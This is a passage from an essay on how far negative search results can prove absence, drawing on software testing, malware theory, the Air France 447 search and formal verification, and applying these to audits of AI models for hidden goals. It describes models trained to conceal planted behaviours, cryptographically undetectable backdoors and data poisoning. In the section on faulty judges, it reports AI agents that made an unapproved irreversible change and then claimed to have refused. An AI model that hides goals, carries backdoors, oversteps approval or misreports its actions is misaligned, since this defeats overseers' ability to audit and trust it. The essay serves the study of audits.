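# Proving absence in software testing, malware analysis and weapons inspection, and what it teaches AI audits

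## What a search that finds nothing can show

Software certifiers, malware analysts and arms inspectors all have to judge whether something is absent, such as an error in a flight computer's code, a hidden program on a laptop or a few kilograms of undeclared plutonium. Companies that build AI models now face the same task when they examine a model for goals or behaviours that nobody meant it to have. Finding the thing settles the question, but finding nothing could mean either that it is absent or that the search missed it, and the result alone is not enough to determine which.

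The best-known statement of the problem comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) wrote that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". His example was a circuit in his Eindhoven university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> such pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each, the machine would need more than 10,000 years to multiply them all. A tester can therefore try only a negligible fraction and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Users still need every result to be right, because nobody knows in advance which few the machine will have to compute.

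At a conference in Rome in October 1969, Dijkstra repeated that testing shows the presence of bugs and not their absence. He was answering the American computer scientist Alan Perlis, who had suggested that a number of well-chosen test cases would exhaust the testing problem. The proceedings appeared as the NATO Science Committee's *Software Engineering Techniques* (1970).

"Never" is stronger than his own argument supports. In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, he allowed that a tester could in principle establish correctness by trying every possible input. That is infeasible for 27-bit numbers, but a circuit for two 4-bit numbers has only 256 cases. He also allowed that a tester could study how the mechanism works inside and show that if certain cases come out right, all the others must too. The programmer Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*,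 adds that tests establish that the tested inputs work, and sometimes those are the only inputs anyone cares about. For example, a calendar function that works for every date within 10,000 years of today has passed some seven million tests, and few users need it to handle other dates.

In each of these cases, the tester either checks everything or has an argument that covers what they didn't check. Most searches do neither, so finding nothing is evidence of absence that can be weak or strong.

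### How much a negative finding is worth

A *negative finding* is a search result that shows no flaw of the kind the search looked for. Its value depends mainly on the *detection probability*, the chance that the search finds a flaw that is there. The miss rate is one minus the detection probability. The *false alarm rate* is the chance that the search reports a flaw that is not there.

Misses and false alarms are separate errors, as an example from Wayne shows. A function looks up an item in a list and returns the item before it. If the item comes first in the list, nothing precedes it and the program fails. A tester who forgets that case gets a clean result from a broken program, which is a miss. An automatic prover, a tool that tries to establish that a program meets stated conditions for all inputs, caught the error at once. After Wayne repaired the function, however, the prover raised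 a false alarm about an empty list, a situation that could not arise.

Suppose that, before any search, a system has a 10 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw, and that the search never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such systems, we would expect 100 to be flawed and 900 to be sound. A search with a detection probability of 50 percent would catch 50 of the flawed systems and pass the other 50 along with the 900 sound ones, so a system that passes would have about a 5.3 percent chance of being flawed (50 in 950). With a detection probability of 95 percent, only 5 flawed systems would pass, and that chance would fall to about 0.55 percent (5 in 905).

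| Detection probability | Flawed systems that pass | All systems that pass | Chance of a flaw after a negative finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 950 | 5.3% |
| 80% | 20 | 920 | 2.2% |
| 95% | 5 | 905 | 0.55% |
| 99% | 1 | 901 | 0.11% |

In general, with a prior chance *p*, a detection probability *d* and a false alarm rate *f*, the chance that remains after a negative finding is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

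False alarms weaken a negative finding because sound systems then pass less often. If *f* equals *d*, a 10 percent starting chance of a flaw stays at 10 percent, however high *d* is. The result also depends on the prior: after the 95 percent search finds nothing, someone who started from an even chance of a flaw ends at 4.8 percent, compared with half a percent for someone who started at 10 percent.

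Absence is harder to prove in a larger system. Dijkstra observed that if each of *N* components is correct with probability *p*, the whole program is correct with probability roughly *p*<sup>*N*</sup>. For a thousand components, each 99.9 percent likely to be correct, that is about 37 percent. An inspector of a large system therefore needs very reliable negative findings about its parts.

All of this assumes a known detection probability. Often nobody knows it, so "we looked carefully and found nothing" could fit any row of the table.

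### A search that could not have succeeded

The search for Air France Flight 447 shows the effect a wrong figure can have. The plane crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with 228 people aboard. French investigators calculated that the wreck had to be within 40 nautical miles of the last known position. For 31 days, crews on two ships listened along the intended flight path for the acoustic beacons on the two flight recorders, and heard nothing. Sonar searches in August 2009 and in the spring of 2010 also failed. The investigators then asked a group of search analysts to map where the wreck was likely to be, based on everything known, including the failed searches.

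In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014), Stone, Keller and colleagues apply the calculation above to places. They represented the possible locations of the wreck by 75,000 points, each with a weight. After a failed search, they multiplied each point's weight by one minus the probability that the search would have detected a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to add up to one. This raised the weight of unsearched points and removed most of the weight from points that a good search had covered.

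For the beacon search, the analysts assumed that the sensors had a 90 percent chance of detecting a working beacon within range. They went no higher for any sensor because figures from manufacturers and operators had tended to be optimistic in earlier searches. Records of other crashes suggested that a beacon survives 80 percent of the time. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of detecting at least one was 92 percent. If they always survived or failed together, it was 72 percent. The analysts leaned towards the second case and settled on 77 percent. Every point close enough to a ship's track therefore kept 23 percent of its weight.

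Investigators found the wreck on 3 April 2011, one week into the 2011 search, in an area that the listening ships had covered thoroughly. A recovered beacon gave no signal when they connected it to a fully charged battery. Both beacons had apparently failed in the crash, so the real chance of detecting them during those 31 days was close to zero. The map that investigators used to plan the 2011 search allowed for this by giving the area less weight without ruling it out. Because the analysts doubted the beacons, they also drew an alternative map that assumed neither had worked, and the wreck lay in a high-probability part of that one. A published comment, *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), points out that the planners would not have found the aircraft if they had treated the area as cleared.

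The 77 percent estimate was made with care. It was based on crash records and a calculation of how sound travels through water, and it included a discount for optimism. But it was an average over many crashes, while this search depended on two devices that a single event could silence, and listening for more days would not have helped.

Stone and colleagues had a better method for handling another failure in the same case. Aircraft had flown over the sea for almost six days before anyone saw debris, which seemed unlikely if the flights had worked as assumed. So the analysts assigned a 70 percent chance that the flights had been ineffective for unknown reasons. Analysts can make the same allowance for any search. If the search with a 95 percent detection probability also has a 20 percent chance of not working at all, its effective detection probability drops to 76 percent, and the chance of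 a flaw after a negative finding rises from 0.55 to about 2.6 percent. For a very sensitive search, the chance that it did not work at all can matter more than its sensitivity.

### What an internal model audit does

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers and predicts the next piece of text. Training sets the *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine what each layer computes. The *activations* are the numbers the layers produce as they process a particular text, so they differ from text to text. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account by Claude's maker, Anthropic, compares activations to neural activity in a brain because they carry the content of the computation, but nobody can read that content directly.

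A *model audit* examines an AI model for hidden or unintended goals, behaviours or capabilities. For example, an auditor would like to know whether the model has an objective it would not disclose if asked directly (Steinhardt, 2026, *Foundation Models for Oversight*). Some audit tools are *black-box*, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested several, including writing the opening words of the model's answer and making the model continue from there. An *internal* model audit also uses *white-box* tools, which read or alter the model's activations or weights.

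The simplest white-box tool is a *probe*, which can be an ordinary linear or logistic regression (*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, 2026). A researcher trains it on activations with known labels, such as those from honest and dishonest answers, and then uses it to flag the same pattern elsewhere. In *steering*, the auditor instead adds a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs and watches how its answers change. Sheshadri and colleagues obtained one such pattern by subtracting the activations for dishonest responses from those for honest ones.

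A *sparse autoencoder* splits each activation into a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers interpret an entry by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Finally, some models describe activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one copy of the model writes a description of an activation and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt version accurate.

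These tools make both kinds of error. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can have gaps that are hard to predict, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note, and an auditor will miss whatever falls into them. The models that write descriptions sometimes invent details. In one of Anthropic's examples, the description mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. The company's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders all need a trained dictionary or labelled examples. A probe for dishonesty is little use for finding a flaw that nobody has collected examples of.

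One reason to examine a model's internals is that its outputs may be becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for someone reading that reasoning to catch.

This only partly resembles Dijkstra's advice to stop treating the mechanism as a black box. Dijkstra wanted to look inside so that he could reason from the cases tried to all the cases not tried, whereas auditors who read activations usually do so on a sample of texts. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, took the activations for several of their tools from 50 general-purpose prompts. Those tools can't find a behaviour that leaves no trace on those 50. Methods that work from the weights, such as those Shone and Dunlap built to compare a retrained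 model with its earlier version, avoid this limit. Their negative findings still aren't proofs, because the methods have a miss rate.

### Four questions for the older fields

The answers to four questions largely determine whether a practice from software certification, malware analysis or arms inspection can help audit AI models.

1. *Is the flaw an accident, or is it hidden on purpose?* A wiring error in Dijkstra's multiplier would have stayed where it was whatever the tester tried next. Someone who hides a thing can choose the spot where the search is weakest, and a detection probability measured on accidents is then too high. With AI models the hiding may need no human hand, if training produces a model that conceals its own goals. Sheshadri and colleagues imitated this. Their models often confessed to a planted behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to.

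2. *Does the object change after the inspection?* A negative finding covers the object as it was on the day. Sheshadri and colleagues could give a large model a hidden behaviour with a single pass over 6,000 sample conversations, half of which had nothing to do with it. A model that passes an audit can pick up a flaw in later training on that scale.

3. *Is there a declaration or a specification to check against?* Dijkstra, in *A position paper on Software Reliability*, treated a specification as a contract between the author of a program and its user. A state's list of its nuclear material has a similar use, since any mismatch between list and store is itself a finding. The document can be wrong, of course, and Wayne stresses that a proof shows only that a program conforms to its specification. For AI models the difficulty comes earlier. A developer can write down how a model ought to behave,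 but has no inventory of the goals that training put into the weights.

4. *Can anyone measure the inspector's detection probability?* The analysts of Flight 447 had to estimate theirs, because nobody can crash the same aircraft a thousand times. Auditors of AI models can plant a behaviour, let a colleague search for it and count the successes. In one such test Anthropic reports success in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with its describing models, and at that rate a negative finding would lower a 10 percent suspicion only to about 9 percent. Such a count holds for planted behaviours. A goal that arose by itself in training may be easier to find or much harder.

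## What theory rules out and what proof can establish

An auditor whose tools find a planted behaviour in 12 to 15 percent of attempts would like better ones, but theory rules out a tool that gives the right answer for every computer program. In the 1930s the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. In a 1951 dissertation, the American logician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost everything else a program might do.

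*Rice's theorem* rules out any procedure that always finishes and correctly decides, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The theorem applies to whether a program will ever delete a file, but not to whether its text contains the word "delete", which is easy to check.

*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) shows that no virus detector can be perfect. For any program P, one can build a new program that runs P, diverting any file changes to a temporary copy, and then infects a real file. The new program acts as a virus exactly when P finishes. A perfect detector could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

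### Cohen's contradictory virus

The computer scientist Fred Cohen had reached the same conclusion three decades earlier with a more direct argument. Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987) defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. His argument in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) runs as follows.

1. Suppose that someone has a perfect detector, D. Given any program, D finishes and answers "virus" if the program is one and "not a virus" otherwise.
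2. Write a program, CV, that begins by running D on CV itself. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program. If D answers "virus", CV infects nothing.
3. If D answers "virus", then CV never infects anything and is not a virus, so D has raised a false alarm.
4. If D answers "not a virus", then CV goes on to infect, so D has missed a virus.

D is wrong either way, so no perfect detector exists. Watching programs run instead of reading them does not help in general, Cohen argued. A compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, meets the definition of a virus whenever it compiles a new version of itself, and that is legitimate work. (It is also the opening for the trusting-trust attack, in which a compiler passes hidden code to its successors.)

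The argument proves only that every detector gets some program wrong, and that program does not have to defeat other detectors. CV contradicts only D, and a different detector could classify it correctly. Cohen made the same point with his sample virus, which marked infected files with 1234567 in the first line. A scanner that looked for that line would catch the virus every time, but it would miss a new version that wrote 123456.

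A detector can also avoid all misses if its users accept enough false alarms. Evans gives the extreme case of a detector that answers "virus" to everything. A more useful one would approve only programs that contain no instruction for changing a file. It would reject many harmless programs, but no program it approved could infect anything. In the formula for the value of a negative finding, a detection probability of 100 percent reduces the remaining chance of a flaw to zero, provided that some sound systems still pass, though few do. Cohen described a computer system built on this principle that could only display files, which kept it from spreading viruses but also meant that nobody could write software on it.

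The theorems also assume a machine with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so one could in principle run a program until it either stops or returns to an earlier state, after which it must repeat itself forever. Evans takes as an example a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, which has 2<sup>131,072</sup> possible states. (Evans gives that number 81 digits; it has more than 39,000.)

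A language model is in the same position. It does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text, so an auditor could determine whether any prompt up to a given length produces a given answer by trying them all. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, the number of prompts exactly 1,000 pieces long has about 4,700 digits. The number of possible prompts, rather than Rice's theorem, therefore prevents a perfect audit. Dijkstra met the same obstacle with his multiplier, on a far smaller scale.

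### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

For one class of flaws, cryptography also rules out an imperfect search that catches most hidden behaviours in reasonable time. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can give some machine-learning models a backdoor, a hidden means of changing their answers, that no efficient search will find.

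The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, the kind of assumption that modern encryption also needs. If the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, the result covers any model. If the auditor also has the weights and the training data, Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for two simple kinds of learner, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, and neither is close to a large language model. The result also requires someone who knows how to tamper with the model and does so deliberately. It therefore does not cover models trained in the ordinary way, and it gives no reason to think that a goal that arose by accident would be this well hidden.

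When the auditor distrusts the developer, a negative finding cannot exclude such a backdoor, so the auditor also needs evidence about how the developer made the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a trainer could prove mathematically that it ran an agreed training procedure correctly, but they say this is much harder to arrange when the client also relies on the trainer to choose the procedure.

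A cruder way to install a backdoor is to add poisoned examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that backdoors which enter only through the labels of such examples cannot have this kind of protection. If training learned the trigger rule from the labelled examples, then training is an efficient way to learn it, and a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by running the same procedure. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

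This mainly helps someone who already knows that a backdoor exists. The defender needs examples of inputs that trigger it, and an auditor examining an unfamiliar model has none. Kaneko states that recovering the rule is a different problem from detecting that one exists.

### Software that comes with a proof

Formal proof is the only method here that establishes absence in systems too large to test exhaustively. Engineers write a *specification*, a mathematical statement of what a program must do, and use the program's code to prove that it meets the specification for every input. A separate program, the proof checker, checks each step of the proof. Rice's theorem allows this because it rules out a procedure that would work on every program, while these engineers need a proof for only one program and can write that program with the proof in mind.

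A well-known example is seL4, a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. In 2009 its developers finished proving that the kernel's code in the programming language C does what the specification describes and nothing more. For some types of processor they have extended the proof to the machine code, and they have also proved that one application cannot alter or read another's data without permission. Proofcraft (2026), a company that develops the proofs, announced in August that the guarantee against unauthorised reading now covers AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design.

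The seL4 project reports that more than 15 years of tests and use have exposed no departure from the specification in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of code or assumption that the proofs did not cover, including the start-up code.

Those figures come from the project itself. Outsiders gave a second verified program, the C compiler CompCert, a harder test. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with exactly one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the output and compared the results. If one compiler's result differed from the rest, that compiler was probably at fault.

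"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes a three-year project that reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 development teams. Two widely used open-source compilers, GCC and LLVM, accounted for 79 and 202 of them. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. GCC's developers classed 25 of the GCC bugs as serious enough to block a release, and 49 of the 79 were in the middle end, the stage that rewrites a program to make it run faster.

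CompCert has a proof that its main translation stages preserve the meaning of the program. Yang and colleagues found six errors that made it silently produce wrong code, all in an unproved part of the front end, the first stage. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the requirement that a certain number fit into 16 bits. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, caught those. They also found a handful of crashes, but no bugs in the middle end after about six years of processor time.

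That last result is only a negative finding from testing. It is a strong one, though, because the same tool found middle-end bugs in every other compiler in the study, so it was evidently likely to detect bugs of that kind.

### What a proof leaves out

A recent test of a program verified in Lean, a language for writing both programs and machine-checked proofs, had a similar outcome. Ten AI agents had written and verified lean-zip, a version of the common compression library zlib. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer's report from April 2026, describes how an AI agent tried to break lean-zip in some 105 million runs on malformed or random input. The agent found no memory error in the verified code, but it found that a 156-byte file could crash the archive reader, which had no proofs, and that Lean's runtime, the supporting code every Lean program needs,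 had a memory flaw.

One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged at both steps would also satisfy this theorem. The theorem doesn't cover files that the compressor didn't make, and the archive reader failed when given such a file.

A proof also depends on assumptions about everything beneath the program. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them: about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on Arm processors, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, hardware that works as described, and attached devices that do not overwrite the kernel's memory. The proof that secrets do not leak excludes timing, so an attacker could infer a secret from how long an operation takes without contradicting the proof. An inspector can use such a list to see where a fault could still be.

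The result also depends on the proof checker being correct. seL4's developers leave this assumption off their list because it is of a different kind, and they consider an error in the checker very unlikely. Their checker, Isabelle/HOL, is designed so that users need to trust only a small amount of code. But in July 2026 the checker in Lean, another proof system, accepted a false proof. According to a notice on the security site Openwall (2026), somebody published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean's core checker accepted it, and an independent checker also failed to catch the error. Within three days another programmer had traced the false proof to a bug in Lean's core.

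Proofs used to take experts years, which kept them rare, but that is changing quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs rule out only crashes and memory errors at 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of one processor type running Linux. A library with these proofs could still return wrong answers. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove. They write for a company that sells verification, but the bugs in CompCert and lean-zip support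 their argument.

### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is a program, so in principle engineers can prove things about it. One established kind of proof, a *robustness bound*, shows that the network gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given one. For an image classifier, it might show that changing the brightness of each pixel by up to one percent can't change how the network labels a particular photo of a stop sign.

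A simple way to get such a bound is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Each layer takes the range of values its inputs could have and computes a range that is sure to contain its outputs. These ranges tend to be too wide. Suppose that two units always carry the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the calculation doesn't account for the two values being equal, so it gives a range from −1 to 1. Over many layers the extra width can grow until the bound is still correct but too wide to be useful. Methods that track how the units' values are related give tighter bounds but need more computation.

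The cryptographic result also limits robustness certification. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a backdoored classifier could be indistinguishable from a robust one even though every input has a close neighbour that changes its answer. An efficient method could not tell the two apart, so to avoid ever certifying the backdoored classifier, it would have to reject the robust one too. And a robustness bound holds only near the inputs the auditor chose, so it does not cover a trigger phrase that nobody thought of.

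*Compact proofs* start from an explanation of how the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried the idea on small models trained to pick the largest of several numbers. For lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, checking every case means running the model on nearly 17 million lists. If a researcher thinks the model attends most strongly to the largest number and copies it, a program can use the weights to check how much more strongly the model attends to one number than another, for each of only 4,096 ordered pairs. From checks like these, the program calculates an accuracy that the model is certain to reach.

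If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the guarantee becomes weaker but stays true. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the method as a way to grade explanations, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound from a shorter proof. This is attractive to auditors because most interpretability tools give no warning when their user has misread the model.

The models in that 2024 work had one layer and lacked components that ordinary language models have. Further papers on the method followed in 2024 and 2025. The original work identified noise as the main difficulty. The proof must assume that anything the explanation does not account for is as harmful as possible, and these small allowances add up. One proposed remedy is to guarantee only typical cases, which would give up the worst-case guarantee that a proof of absence requires.

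A proof of accuracy also can't rule out hidden behavior. A model proven to answer correctly on at least 99.9 percent of inputs could still do anything on the other 0.1 percent, and a backdoor needs far fewer inputs than that.

### Stating "has no hidden goal"

Even with better proof methods, an auditor would still need an exact statement to prove. Some statements about hidden behaviour are easy to make exact. In Kaneko's experiments, the backdoored models replied with one fixed sentence, and "no prompt of up to 1,000 word pieces produces this sentence" is precise enough for a proof checker. A hidden goal is harder to specify because it could appear in countless different answers, most of which would not be suspicious from another model.

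Evans describes the same trouble with malware. A program that replaces the advertisements in web pages may be malicious, an ad blocker the owner wanted, or something the owner accepted in exchange for a free service. The code can be identical in all three cases, while the owner's wishes differ. Similarly, a model may recommend a supplier because the supplier is the best option, or may favour it regardless. To tell which, an auditor has to ask what the model would recommend if the supplier were worse, and repeat the question for every other interest the model might serve.

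One could instead define a goal by its traces inside the model, but this requires a rule for which patterns of weights or activations amount to a goal, and researchers have not agreed on one. An auditor might prove that a probe's reading stays below some threshold on all inputs, but this would not prove that the model lacks the goal.

The seL4 specification describes everything the kernel may do, and the proof excludes all other behavior, so nobody had to list the hidden functions the kernel might contain. A similar specification for a language model would have to define mathematically which answers are acceptable for every possible request. Developers train models on examples largely because they cannot write such a specification.

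People can write a formal specification for the software around an AI model. The isolation proved for the seL4 kernel is meant to let critical components run safely beside untrusted ones. A model confined this way could not read or alter another program's data without permission, whatever its goals, as long as the kernel's assumptions hold. The proof would not cover harm through a permitted channel, such as bad advice that a user follows.

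## How much can be concluded from tests without a failure

Most programs have not been proved correct, so the people who approve them rely largely on tests. If a program passes every test, they can use statistics to put an upper limit on how often it fails, provided that the tests are independent and resemble real use.

Suppose that a program fails a random test with probability *p*. It then passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the failure rate at which a clean run of that length would be a 5 percent event, set

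(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A program that fails more often than this would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing all *n* tests. Statisticians therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. This does not mean that the rate has a 95 percent chance of being that low, because that probability would depend on what the assessor believed before testing.

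To exclude a failure rate of one in 1,000, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 clean tests. The software-based part of the reactor protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had a target of one failure in 1,000 demands (events the system must respond to). If one test fails, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, so one failure in about 4,700 tests supports the same claim as none in 3,000.

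If a program runs continuously and fails at a constant rate *r*, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without a failure is e<sup>−*rt*</sup>, and the same steps give *t* = 3/*r*. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a billion hours then takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

### Claims beyond the reach of testing

Claims of this size are normal for equipment on which lives depend. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing ten thousand copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce a failure, and they noted that budgets for such equipment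 rarely allow more than ten copies.

Butler and Finelli also checked whether testers could shorten testing by extrapolating. In an earlier experiment, programmers had tested and repaired six programs and recorded how the failure rate fell with each repair. One program went from failing on 98 percent of inputs to failing on fewer than one in 1,000 after six repairs. Butler and Finelli assumed that this trend would continue down to the target rate, which favours the tester. Finding the last bug that had to be removed would still have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. They also could not justify multiplying the failure rates of several separately written versions to get a lower combined rate, because such versions can fail on the same input.

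Butler and Finelli's argument has an exception for systems that receive few inputs and that engineers can test quickly. If a program handles one input an hour and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to about 32. At one input a month, it falls to 16 days. An AI model fits this exception better than a flight computer does, because its developer can run many copies at once. But somebody must also judge whether each result is correct, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that this often takes longer than producing it.

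Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different method in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They used Bayesian reasoning, as the Flight 447 analysts did. If an assessor knows almost nothing about a program beforehand and it then runs for *t* hours without failing, its chance of running for another *s* hours without failing is roughly *t*/(*t* + *s*). The chance of another *t* hours is therefore about even, and after one year without a failure the chance of ten more is only 1 in 11. Anyone who tests a program for a few thousand hours and claims it will run for a billion without failing must have been nearly as confident before the tests. Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence for such confidence, including good engineering practice and experience with similar products, and found it too weak.

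### Starting from the worst defensible belief

Few assessors can justify a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. An engineer might be able to defend no more than the statement that the rate is 75 percent likely to be below one in 100,000. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only the few statements that the assessor can defend. It takes every complete prior consistent with those statements, updates each one on the test results and gives the least favourable answer.

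Assuming less about the failure rate before testing can greatly increase the number of failure-free tests needed to support a claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) starts with a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. With that prior, 4,602 failure-free demands give a 99 percent probability that the next 46 will also succeed. The paper then keeps only three facts from the prior: the probabilities that the rate is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and higher than that. The same claim then requires 46,861 failure-free demands. With other cut-off points and other claims, the requirement ranges from about 39,000 to 52,000, compared with 4,602 each time under the full prior.

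The worst prior in that example puts nearly all its weight on a failure rate of about one in 4,200. This rate is the worst case because a much higher one would almost certainly have caused a failure in the tests, and a much lower one would add little to the risk of a failure over the next 46 demands.

A single failure raises the number of demands required. Under the uniform prior, the total doubles to 9,229. Under the worst-case prior, it rises from 46,861 to 52,320, and if the assessor's initial statements about the failure rate are too weak, no number of later successes will restore the claim. Salako and Muhammad cite 1997 work by Littlewood and David Wright showing that, after a developer repairs a fault, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume the repair changed nothing than to start counting again from zero. An AI developer who retrains a model after a failed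 evaluation and reports only the second result is restarting the count.

Conservative Bayesian inference guards against beliefs that the assessor cannot defend, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. To establish the reliability that Butler and Finelli discussed, the assessor would still need strong grounds for confidence before the first test.

### Why a long clean run can lower confidence

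All these figures assume that each test is independent of the others. At the opposite extreme, a single cause determines every outcome, so the program passes all the tests or fails them all, and every test after the first adds no information. A program with a failure rate slightly above one in 10,000 would then have about a 99.99 percent chance of passing any number of tests.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, calculated how a small doubt about the independence of tests affects confidence in a system. Their assessors wanted to show a failure rate below one in 10,000, the target for a hardwired backup system at Sizewell B. They gave a 5 percent probability to positive correlation, in which successes tend to follow successes and failures tend to follow failures, and another 5 percent to negative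 correlation. As tests without a failure accumulated, the lowest confidence in meeting the target that was consistent with these beliefs rose, peaked and then fell towards zero. The doubt about positive correlation caused the fall, while the possibility of negative correlation had almost no effect.

A program that fails once in 100,000 demands is well within the target, but it has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing a million tests. If the tests are too easy, or the judge cannot recognise a failure, the program will pass all million every time. As the number of tests without a failure grows, faulty testing becomes a better explanation than a program that is good but imperfect.

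The confidence need not collapse if the program might have no faults, since a perfect program would also pass every test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give a formula for this case. An assessor who starts out 70 percent sure that the program is free of faults, and puts a 5 percent probability on the test results being positively correlated, can approach but never exceed 93 percent confidence in the target by testing alone. Starting out that sure may be plausible for a simple reactor protection system, but not for the software of a self-driving car. For such software, Salako and Zhao found that a few isolated failures can eventually leave the assessor more confident than no failures would, because they are evidence that the successes are not one long correlated run.

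A faulty judge is a practical danger in tests of AI agents, models that act through software tools. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models on simulated customer-service and IT tasks. One task required a review board's approval before an irreversible change, and the correct behaviour was to stop and wait. One family of models made the change but wrote that it had refused. A judge who read only the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal. Khurdi caught the damage by comparing the database before and after each run.

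Correlation is common in AI tests too, because their designers often write many prompts from a few templates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* measures how closely their outcomes agree. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 prompts provide roughly as much evidence as 880 independent ones. The correction is approximate, but ignoring correlation always makes a clean result look stronger than it is. The problem is worse when an expert attacks a model by hand and chooses each prompt based on the last answer, because a hundred prompts chosen this way count as a single trial.

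### Estimating what the tests have not yet reached

The 3/*n* bound uses only the number of tests and the fact that none failed. A tester usually knows more, such as which parts of the program each test reached. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses that information for *fuzzing*, in which a tool called a fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes.

Böhme borrowed the method from ecology. An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest finds some species many times, others once, and misses many altogether. The species found once give an idea of how many are missing. In fuzzing, each input is an insect, and its species is the path it takes through the program's code, together with whether the program crashes. The chance that the next input belongs to a new species is roughly

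*f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*,

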